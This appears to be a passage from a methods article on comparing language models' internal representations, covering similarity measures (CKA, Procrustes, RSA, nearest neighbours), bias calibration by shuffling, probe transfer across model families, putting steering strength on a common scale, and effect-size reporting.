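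However, predicting correctness from activations does not show that the model has settled on an answer. When Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. The depth at which an answer becomes readable also depends on the prompt. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) used a tuned lens to find where the correct labels became readable in Gemma 2 2B as it classified comments. This depth varied with the method used to adapt the prompt, although the weights stayed the same.

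Matching layers by relative depth is the safest default because the researcher can choose the layers before seeing any results. Repeating the comparison a few layers higher and lower shows how much the results depend on that choice.

### Four measures that need no shared coordinates

Models with different coordinates can still be compared by how they arrange the same texts. Let $X$ contain one model's activations for $n$ texts, one text per row, and $Y$ the other model's activations for the same texts in the same order, both after centring. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

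$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high when pairs of texts with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. This is the scale that Usama and Chang used.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

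$$d(X, Y) = \min_Q \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F$$

If the models differ in width, the researcher first has to bring them to a common number of dimensions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of texts in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Mutual nearest neighbours, the measure Wolfram and Schein used, is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

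$$\text{mKNN}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ texts closest to text $i$ in the first model.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Changes that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Shift, rotation, uniform rescaling | Stretching some directions more than others |
| Procrustes distance | Shift and rotation; uniform rescaling only if both sets are first scaled to equal size | Any other change in the distances |
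| RSA | Rotation, uniform rescaling, and anything else that keeps the distances in the same order | Changes in that order |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, uniform rescaling, and anything else that keeps each text's $k$ nearest neighbours | Changes in who the neighbours are |

The last two rows assume cosine or Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, a shift also changes the result unless the researcher centres the activations first.

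An older method, canonical correlation analysis, is unaffected by any invertible linear map. Khaous and Wisniewski write that many researchers abandoned it because it treats directions with high and low variance alike, which makes trained and untrained networks look similar. CKA instead depends too heavily on high-variance directions. When Raju (2026) removed the leading principal component from a set of representations in *Geometric Stability*, their CKA with the originals fell to 0.27.

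The effect could be even larger in some language models. Suppose one direction has 59% of the variance, as the largest coordinate does in Qwen2.5-7B, and 100 others share the rest equally. Removing that direction would leave a CKA of only 0.07 with the original activations. Two such models may therefore have a high CKA just because their largest coordinates respond to the same texts.

None of these measures can show that one model represents an emotion more strongly than another. They compare how texts are arranged relative to one another, and a general increase in strength would scale all the distances between texts equally, leaving the arrangement the same.

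### How width and depth inflate similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated models can have a high CKA. If the models have widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, there are $d_x d_y$ covariances between their coordinates. In a finite sample these are never exactly zero, and CKA adds up their squares, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. For independent activations with variance 1 in every direction, the expected sum is

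$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert C\rVert_F^2\right] = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $C$ is the matrix of covariances between the two models. After division by the denominator of CKA, the chance level rises with width divided by sample size. For normally distributed activations and equal widths $d$, it works out at about

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 texts, two unrelated models would score about 0.33 if both have width 512 and about 0.80 if both have width 4,096. Lowering the wider pair's score to 0.05 would require almost 78,000 texts.

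Real activations do not have equal variance in all directions. When the calculation allows for unequal variances, the participation ratio replaces $d$. Reblitz-Richardson measured a raw participation ratio of 43 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which would give a chance level of only 0.04 with 1,024 texts. The bias in language models may therefore be much smaller than their width suggests, although standardization increases it by raising the participation ratio. The bias still matters in practice. With the sample fixed at 1,024 images, Gröger and colleagues found that the score needed to beat chance rose with width in two families of vision models, with a correlation of 0.88.

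Mutual nearest neighbours avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width. In an unrelated model, each of a text's $k$ neighbours has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its neighbours in the other model, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mKNN}] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

With ten neighbours and 1,024 texts, the score expected by chance is $10/1023 \approx 0.0098$. With 100 neighbours, it is 0.098. A score of 0.10 is therefore about ten times chance with ten neighbours but barely above chance with 100, even on the same texts.

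Depth adds a separate bias when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. With $M = L_A L_B$ layer pairs, where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the numbers of layers, Gröger and colleagues derive the limit

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how widely chance scores scatter, and $C$ is now a constant. The logarithm grows slowly. Going from two 12-layer models to two 48-layer models multiplies the number of pairs by 16, but raises the second term by only a quarter. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which reduces the inflation further.

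### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by destroying the relation between the models and measuring what similarity is left. They keep one model's activations in order and shuffle the rows of the other, so that each text in the first model is paired with the activation for a random text in the second. They use the same shuffle for all layers, recompute the similarity of every layer pair and record the maximum. After at least 200 repetitions, they add the observed maximum to the list of shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

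$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the observed score. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect match remains 1. The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose two wide models have a CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80, while two narrow ones have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.25 for the wide pair and 0.50 for the narrow pair.

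Each shuffle must repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer pair. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best still gave inflated scores. The method also assumes that any text could have swapped places with any other, which isn't true of prompts written from a few templates. They advise shuffling within groups of prompts that share a template, or moving whole groups together.

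A score above the threshold shows that two models respond to something in common, but it may be trivial. In Wolfram and Schein's example, many of the seven shared neighbours were texts that ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Shuffling the texts removes similarities due to trivial features as well as those due to more interesting ones, so calibration cannot show which kind produced the score.

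### What remains of the claimed convergence

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision model.

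| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours ($k$ = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of pairs. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared, but only for measures that depend on all the distances. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the case against global convergence rests partly on bias-corrected CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, so the correction also overturns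 less of the original evidence than it might seem to.

The increase with capability also depends on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 mostly newer language models. The models' MMLU scores correlated with their neighbour overlap with a vision model at 0.26 and 0.46 on two sets of short captions, but at 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. This last correlation was still 0.66 after calibration. Overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on school maths problems, so it isn't a general measure of ability.

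On the Wikipedia captions, their best match between Qwen3-8B and a vision model was 0.143, about 15 times chance. The overlap between Qwen3-8B and another language model was around 0.5 for many pairs of layers. The two language models were far more alike than a language model and a vision model, but even at their best-matching layers they disagreed on about half of each text's neighbours. The best match never involved a final layer, which is a reason not to compare models at their final layers by default.

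### The choice of stimuli can outweigh the choice of measure

Every measure above is computed on a fixed set of inputs. To find out how much the choice of inputs matters, Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels, because their correct arrangement is known in advance. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane using two resonance frequencies of the vocal tract. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to score how well each of 27 speech representations reproduced this layout in 15 languages.

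In English, pre-trained speech models scored 0.0545 higher on average than simple acoustic features. But two random sets of five of the 28 English vowel categories would give advantages that differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times that 0.0545 advantage. The average advantage changed by only 0.005 between using five categories and using all 28. Restricting the choice to sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the difference between sets by only a fifth.

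Coarser categories also made weak representations look better than they were. Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the score of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and that of the six strongest by 0.03.

The study's title is slightly too strong for large sets of categories. Across all 27 representations, the rankings from RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Rankings from two random sets of 14 categories correlated almost as highly, at 0.93. With five categories, the correlation fell to 0.54. Five categories provide only ten distances on which to base a ranking.

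These figures come from speech. Nobody has measured the same effect for emotions or personality traits in language models, but there are signs that it exists. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.897 between language models on problems that most of them failed, and 0.830 on problems that most of them solved. For maths problems, however, CKA was lower on the hard ones (0.76) than on the easy ones (0.89). A researcher who compares how two families arrange a dozen emotions should therefore choose the list before looking at the results, publish it in full, and repeat the analysis with some emotions left out.

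### Moving a probe from one family to another

The rotation used to compute Procrustes distance can also transfer a probe to a model from another family. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) did this with six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They ran 600 neutral sentences through each pair of models, centred both sets of activations and found the rotation that best aligned them. They matched layers at 60% depth, which is the 22nd layer of a 36-layer model and the 29th of a 48-layer one. The table gives the AUC of difference-of-means probes for the Qwen and Gemma models.

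| Task | Probe built in the same model | Probe moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| True and false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will give in to the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |

In the pairs that included Llama or OLMo, moved probes kept 87% to 99% of the AUC above 0.5 on the first three tasks and on a set of dialogues. In the last task, the correct label depends on the model. The probe predicts whether the model will abandon its answer to agree with the user, and the models often did so on different prompts. On prompts where the user's view contradicted the model's own answer, this difference in labels between models explained 98% of the drop. A probe for what the model will do can therefore fail in another family even if the rotation is perfect.

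Alpman and Altun found that the rotation moved probes better than five more flexible maps, including whitening, ridge regression and small neural networks. The moved probes had a median AUC of 0.88 with the rotation and 0.81 to 0.85 with the alternatives, even though the alternatives aligned the neutral sentences more closely, with an average cosine of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the rotation. The rotation still worked best with up to 20,000 sentences.

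A map fitted to minimize error on neutral text shrinks directions in which that text hardly varies, because errors there add little to the total. Some concepts depend on those directions. About 40% of the squared length of the MATH-500 probe lay outside the quarter of directions with the most variance. A rotation does not shrink any direction within the space that the neutral text covers.

A transferred probe can work well even when its direction differs from the native probe's. On MATH-500, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.13, but the transferred probe kept roughly 95% of the AUC above 0.5. Successful transfer also does not put two families on a common scale, because AUC can be high even when their scores have different units or zero points.

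### Computing a contrast inside each model

The need for a map disappears if the researcher computes a number without units inside each model, using the same stimuli, and compares only those numbers. One example is the cosine between two concept directions from the same model, such as sadness and guilt:

$$c_M = \cos(a_M, b_M)$$

Rotating or doubling all of a model's activations leaves $c_M$ unchanged. If $c_M$ is 0.6 in one model and 0.1 in another, the concepts are more closely related in the first, subject to the earlier warnings about large coordinates and chance levels. Dividing the gap between charged and neutral prompts by the spread within each class also gives a number without units.

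Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used many cosines at once. They started with 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which together measure 16 traits such as loneliness, extraversion and positive mood. The correlations between traits form a pattern of 120 numbers, one for each pair. They also built a direction for each trait in 14 Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt described a person through their questionnaire answers, with the answers for one trait set to the maximum or minimum and the rest random. The trait's direction was the difference between the average activations for the maximum and minimum prompts.

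The 16 directions have 120 pairwise cosines, and Hsu and colleagues correlated these with the human pattern. To judge the result against chance, they shuffled the trait names 10,000 times. Each model is compared with the same human data, so no model's activations have to be aligned with another's.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.13 | 0.66 |

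None of the seven base models had a correlation above 0.14. In models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning made little difference. A near-zero correlation is hard to interpret in these small models because their directions were unreliable, and noisy directions pull the correlation toward zero whether or not the model represents the traits.

Qwen 14B's figure of 0.66 also depends partly on the choice of layer. It fell to 0.51 when the layer was fixed at 60% depth, an unusually large drop given that the average change across all 14 models was only 0.035. Even 0.51 is well above the figure for any base model.

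Measures without units can still be biased. In a second analysis, Hsu and colleagues used probes to predict questionnaire answers from activations, then compared the correlations between the predicted traits with those in humans. A slope of 1 would mean the two sets of correlations were equally strong. The slopes were 1.38 to 1.77, which suggests the models exaggerate how closely the traits are related. But when they applied the same probes to artificial data with a true slope of 1, noise alone raised the slope to about 1.5. Two models could therefore differ on this measure only because one has noisier activations.

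### What tokenizers and model size leave uncontrolled

The same text becomes different input for each model family, because each family has its own tokenizer. The last token of a prompt may be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another. Tokenization also affects averages over tokens. Suppose the first token has a norm of 500 in both models, and a sentence has 12 tokens in one and 15 in the other. The first token then contributes a vector of length about 42 to the average in the first model and 33 in the second, so its contribution is 25% larger in the first model solely because of the tokenizer.

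Chat templates, which wrap a prompt in extra formatting tokens, also make comparison harder. Aleksandrov and colleagues added padding to prompts for Gemma 2 2B. The padding was as long as the prompts they were studying but was not optimized for the task. It changed the activations, made existing probes less accurate and lowered the model's performance. Templates of different lengths could have similar effects across families. Alpman and Altun used each model's own template, while Hsu and colleagues gave all their models plain text in the main analysis. Usama and Chang's models differ in tokenizer, training data and type of attention, so their results cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Researchers can at least exclude the first token, end every text with a punctuation mark that both tokenizers keep as a separate token, and measure activations at that mark.

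Size is harder to control for, because a larger model usually has more layers, a wider residual stream and greater ability. In Hsu and colleagues' study, the prompt used to build the directions contained answers to 114 questions in Chinese. A small model may represent loneliness well but fail to follow such a long prompt. Testing whether each model can answer simple questions about the stimuli would help distinguish this failure from a poor representation of loneliness.

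It is safer to compare each family's base model with its post-trained version, and then compare the changes across families. Size, width and usually the tokenizer are the same within such a pair. The correlation with the human pattern rose by similar amounts in both families, 0.43 in Llama 8B and 0.53 in Qwen 14B. This method cancels the tokenizer's effect only if that effect is the same before and after post-training. It may differ if the prompts contain formatting tokens that the base model has rarely seen.

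## How can steering strength be put on a common scale?

To compare steering effects between two models, a researcher has to decide how strongly to steer each one. In the worked case, a vector of fixed length is half as strong, relative to the residual norm, at checkpoint B as at checkpoint A. If B's answers change half as much, training may have made the model harder to steer, or the researcher may have steered it less strongly.

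The same problem arises between layers. In GPT2-XL, a steering vector with a fixed coefficient is almost five times weaker relative to the residual stream at layer 41 than at layer 5.

### Relative steering strength

The usual remedy is to choose the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual norm:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is a unit vector and $c$ is the relative steering strength. If the activation was at right angles to $\hat{v}$, its new cosine with the direction is

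$$\cos(h', \hat{v}) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

and its length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$. A strength of 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees and barely lengthens it. A strength of 0.5 turns it by 27 degrees and adds 12% to its length, and a strength of 1 turns it by 45 degrees and adds 41%. The residual norm appears in neither formula, so the same $c$ produces the same rotation in every layer and model. An activation that already points partly along $\hat{v}$ turns less.

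Relative strength also makes published coefficients easier to compare. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, used coefficients of 40 to 60 in a Qwen model with weights stored in four bits. The mean norm at layer 10 was about 430, so the relative strength was 0.09 to 0.14. The paper puts the norm in unquantized models at about 50, where a coefficient of 7 would have the same relative strength as 60 in the quantized model. A ninefold difference in norm is surprising, because quantization only approximates the original weights. Whatever the cause, a reader who saw only the coefficients 60 and 7 would wrongly think that one intervention was much stronger.

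### Token norm, layer mean or distance between classes

Researchers use three different lengths as the unit of strength.

| Unit | Length of the added vector | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's norm | $c\,\lVert h \rVert$ | Tokens with huge norms receive huge pushes |
| Layer's mean norm | $c \cdot \text{mean}\,\lVert h \rVert$ | Relative strength varies between tokens |
| Distance between class means | $\rho\,\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}} \rVert$ | Depends on the examples behind the direction |

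In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) scale steering strength by each token's activation norm, while Sofroniew and colleagues use the layer's mean norm. The choice hardly matters at the last prompt token of Llama and Qwen models, where norms vary little. Norms vary far more in Gemma-2-9B-it, and with layer-mean scaling, a token with half the mean norm would receive twice the intended relative strength.

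A first token with a very large norm causes problems for both methods. Suppose its norm is 500 and the other 99 tokens have norms of 10. The mean is 14.9, so a nominal strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 7.45, which is about 0.75 of an ordinary token's norm. Scaling by each token's own norm treats the ordinary tokens correctly but adds a vector of length 250 to the first. A researcher can avoid both problems by leaving the first token out of the average and not steering it.

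Even a well-chosen $c$ changes both the angle and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two by rotating every token's activation to the same cosine with the steering direction and then setting its length independently. At a target cosine of 0.7, increasing the length by 20% always gave better predictions of ordinary text than the other lengths they tried, including the original. Two interventions that produce the same angle can therefore damage the model's predictions by different amounts.

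Steering strength can be measured in units of the distance between class means, which is specific to each concept. At $\rho = 1$, the step is as long as the distance between typical inputs with and without the property. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used this unit to steer models toward 17 groups of diagnoses. The typical distance at the steered layer was 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it, so a step of length 10 covers 55% of the distance in Qwen but only 1.5% in Gemma.

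An absolute dose that worked in Qwen changed only 13 of 1,624 diagnoses in Gemma, about as many as a random vector did (12). When Vaidyanathan and colleagues raised the dose to 55% of Gemma's own distance, 118 diagnoses changed and the share of correct diagnoses rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant. They recommend reporting the number of changed outputs with every effect, because an intervention that is too weak can make a model seem hard to steer.

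The paper's own classification experiment may have had this problem, because it used raw strengths of up to 100 in every model. Steering raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen family but by at most 2 points in the six Gemma models. The Gemma models all did best at the maximum strength. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a step of 100 is only 15% of the typical distance at the layer used for generation. The paper describes the dose response as an inverted U in every model, but the Gemma models may not have reached their peak.

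The class distance is also an imperfect unit, because it can change without any change in how the model responds to a step. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared refusal vectors with lengths of 2.8 to 5.9 in Tülu-3-8B. Once scaled to unit length, the vectors all needed steps of similar size to flip the model's decision to refuse or comply. Expressed as multiples of each vector's original length, the same steps ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 on one set of harmful requests, so longer vectors would have looked more efficient because of their length rather than their direction.

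The class distance is an especially awkward unit for comparing checkpoints. If training doubled the distance between the classes and left the residual norm unchanged, a step of $\rho = 1$ would be twice as large at the later checkpoint, and a stronger response there could come from the larger step. The residual norm is the better primary unit for checkpoints, with the class distance reported beside it.

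### Does steerability increase with model size?

Wu and colleagues showed how much the choice of scale can affect a conclusion. Their audit of 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, examined steering and three other reported parallels between language models and brains. To hold the model family fixed, they tested for a trend with size only in five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

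Wu and colleagues started with a simple analysis. They added the raw difference-of-means vector at one fixed layer and coefficient, then measured the rise in the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew steadily with model size, which made steerability look like an emergent ability. But the norms of the raw vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm, so the relative steering strength differed between models. Uncalibrated strengths could produce either this trend or the opposite one. Wu and colleagues note that an earlier study of Llama 2 models found steering less effective in larger models.

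They then scaled every step to the residual norm and used a stricter outcome measure, the contrast between target and control words. A Paris direction had to favour Paris over Tokyo, a Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to favour neither. The main test used 24 concepts, including cities, people, animals and abstractions such as freedom.

Wu and colleagues also replaced hand-picked layers and strengths with a search over three layers and five strengths. They picked the best combination on some of the concepts and measured its effect on the rest. This guards against lucky combinations and lets the layer differ between models, which matters because the best layer varies. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found the strongest effects 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

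| Qwen3 model | Concepts that passed, fixed layer and strength | Concepts that passed, held-out choice | Mean effect, held-out choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With steering fixed at a strength of 1, two thirds of the way through the layers, the results were erratic and could have been mistaken for a collapse in larger models. These results apparently come from only eight concepts, so a single concept changes a figure by 12.5 percentage points. When the setting was chosen on held-out data, steering worked at every model size. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, but this trend was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73).

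This result does not rule out a moderate rise. The largest of the five models is about 4.5 doublings above the smallest, so a slope of 0.73 per doubling would add 3.3 to an average effect of 12. The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of concepts. The five models differ so much that an ordinary regression on their mean effects gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3. Wu and colleagues point out that the models come from separate training runs, so they differ in more than size.

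The study did not isolate units as the cause of the original trend either. In a further test, Wu and colleagues kept the stricter outcome and varied the units separately from the choice of layer and strength. None of the four combinations gave a significant trend. Even raw units at a fixed setting gave a slope of +0.22 with an interval that includes zero (−0.02 to +0.62), so the apparent rise also depended on the lenient outcome measure. The corrections didn't flatten the slope, since the corrected estimate (+0.31) is higher than +0.22. Wu and colleagues write that correcting any one choice "removes" the trend, meaning that it is no longer statistically significant.

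As $c$ increased, the steering effect rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength and then fell as steering disrupted the model's predictions. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so a single strength could be below the peak for one model and above it for another.

The range of settings was also limited. Every model did best at 80% depth, the deepest layer tested, so the best layer may be deeper still. The weakest strength tested was 0.25. In a sample from Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a Paris direction at strength 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street and kept the prose fluent, but at 0.35 the text broke down into repetitions of "Parisian". Many of the measured effects may therefore come from strengths at which the model cannot write usable text, and log-probabilities after a short prompt would not reveal this.

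Steering also worked in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but Wu and colleagues used a coarser grid for those models and left them out of the trend.

### Concepts that remain hard to steer

A common scale doesn't make every concept steerable. At its held-out settings, Qwen3-8B had a mean effect of 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found steering unreliable for many of them, with effects that varied from prompt to prompt. Steering worked better when the individual activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way, and when the two classes were well separated along the steering direction.

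Changing the unit alters neither property. For small steps, multiplying the strength by a positive factor multiplies the effect on every prompt by the same factor, so a prompt that responds in the wrong direction still does. Braun tested an old model, and some of its behaviours might respond better at other strengths, but Raj found a similar problem in newer models. An AI judge scored free-text answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The hallucination score was 1.86 without steering, and steering in either direction raised it to about 2.08. Raj had chosen these strengths carefully using multiple-choice questions, where the same vectors worked.

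### Is equal relative strength an equal dose?

Models may differ in sensitivity even when the relative strength of steering is the same. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Predictive Memory Localization*. They matched the relative strength of steering in several base models and ran the same 500 sets of questions through each. For each model, they measured how far steering in random directions moved its preference between two answers and took the 95th percentile as a threshold. This was 0.177 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.111 in Qwen3.5-2B, so the first model was more sensitive to steering in an arbitrary direction.

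Learned directions showed the opposite pattern. At the earlier of the two layers tested, they exceeded the model's own threshold in about 13% of cases in Qwen3-1.7B and in 28% to 32% of cases in Qwen3.5-2B. Qwen3.5-2B's lower threshold explains part of this difference, but equal relative strength still did not produce equal disturbance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to the norm improves comparability but does not guarantee an equal functional dose.

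Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why vectors of equal length can have unequal effects. They measure disturbance with the KL divergence, which expresses how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. For a small step of length $\alpha$ along $\hat{v}$, the divergence $\kappa$ and the change in a behaviour score $s$ are approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\hat{v}^\top F \hat{v}, \qquad \Delta s \approx \alpha\,\hat{v}^\top \nabla s$$

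where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction, and $\nabla s$ is the gradient of the score. Fixing the length of the step leaves $\hat{v}^\top F \hat{v}$ free to differ between directions, layers and models. Solving the first formula for $\alpha$ and inserting it into the second gives

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{\hat{v}^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{\hat{v}^\top F \hat{v}}}$$

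Steering strength can be put on a common scale by measuring the effect on behaviour at a fixed amount of disturbance. If every activation doubled in length and the predictions stayed the same, the effect and the disturbance produced by a given steering vector would both halve, so their ratio would not change. A comparison at equal disturbance therefore needs no correction for the residual norm.

### Comparing models at an equal side effect

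A fairer comparison would record a dose-response curve for each model and compare the effects at strengths that do equal harm. The harm could be lost fluency, measured as the rise in cross-entropy (the model's average prediction error) on ordinary text. This rise should be measured from each model's own unsteered baseline, using the same texts for every model.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived from a simplified model that cross-entropy rises with the square of the steering strength near zero, and they confirmed this U shape in eleven language models. Suppose that steering with strength $c$ raises cross-entropy by $0.5c^2$ at checkpoint A and $2c^2$ at checkpoint B, while its effect on the concept is $5c$ at A and $8c$ at B.

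| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at equal relative strength ($c = 0.1$) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Strength that raises cross-entropy by 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Effect at that strength | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Training appears to have made the concept easier to steer when the checkpoints are compared at equal relative strength, but harder when they are compared at equal loss of fluency. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second accounts for checkpoint B being more easily disrupted.

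A few measurements at steering strengths near zero are not enough to predict the effect of stronger steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when steering is very strong, the output after the final normalization no longer depends on the prompt, only on the steering vector, so cross-entropy levels off. They suggest finding the strength at which the model breaks down, then choosing the lower strength that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss within a set limit.

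Nobody appears to have used an equal side effect to compare model sizes or training checkpoints, but three studies come close. Luo and colleagues matched the KL divergence across three models from different families. On new factual claims, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy shifted Qwen3-14B's preference between answers by 0.37 in the intended direction and Gemma-3-27B's by 0.13 in the wrong direction. They tested one layer per model and chose not to rank the models. They also caution that matching the divergence fixes an operating point rather than a dose, since the effect at one level of disturbance does not predict the effect at another. In an earlier test on Qwen3-14B, random directions matched in the same way produced, on average, 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, so each point on a dose-response curve needs its own random control.

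Xenos and colleagues reported the highest emotion score each model reached while its fluency and adherence to the prompt both stayed above 85%. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, the scores out of 100 were 58.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 61.9 for Qwen3-8B and 78.9 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 16.5, 19.7 and 23.2 without steering. This suggests that Gemma can express emotion more strongly before its writing suffers. However, the models may have lost different amounts of fluency and adherence, because one may end up just above 85% and another well above it. The study was also designed to compare steering methods rather than models.

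Raj looked for the largest change in behaviour that steering could produce without lowering the score on any of three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With the 1-point limit, not steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. When Raj tested the other 24 on new questions, only nine still had a reliable behavioural effect and a loss within the limit. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Some of the failures may reflect small samples, because the whole margin of error had to stay within the limit.

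The result of a matched comparison depends on which side effect the researcher matches. At Raj's 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems outside the three benchmarks, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. Perplexity, another measure of prediction error, rose by 6.6% on ordinary text. Two checkpoints matched on fluency could still differ in how much steering harms their reasoning, so it helps to report several measures besides the matched one.

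## Which effect size should be reported, and with what uncertainty?

A gap of 4 between charged and neutral prompts means little until we know the spread of readings among prompts of the same kind. An effect size is the gap divided by that spread. The researcher has to choose which spread to divide by and decide how many independent observations the data contain.

### Cohen's d and its relatives

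Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two class means by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1 - 1)s_1^2 + (n_0 - 1)s_0^2}{n_1 + n_0 - 2}}$$

where each class has $n$ readings with standard deviation $s$. In the worked case, $d$ is (6 − 4)/2 = 1 at checkpoint A and (13 − 9)/4 = 1 at checkpoint B. The raw gap doubled, but the direction separates charged from neutral prompts no better than before.

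In small samples, $d$ slightly overestimates the effect. Hedges' $g$ corrects this by multiplying $d$ by $1 - 3/(4N - 9)$, where $N$ is the total number of readings. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives an example with ten ratings of each of two films, where $d$ is 1.13 and $g$ is 1.08. With 1,000 prompts, the correction is less than a tenth of a percent.

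The $d'$ of signal detection theory measures the same distance, but researchers can calculate it from the share of hits $H$ and the share of false alarms $F$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The earlier threshold of 5 gives 69% hits and 31% false alarms at checkpoint A, and 98% hits and 84% false alarms at checkpoint B. Both pairs yield a $d'$ of 1.

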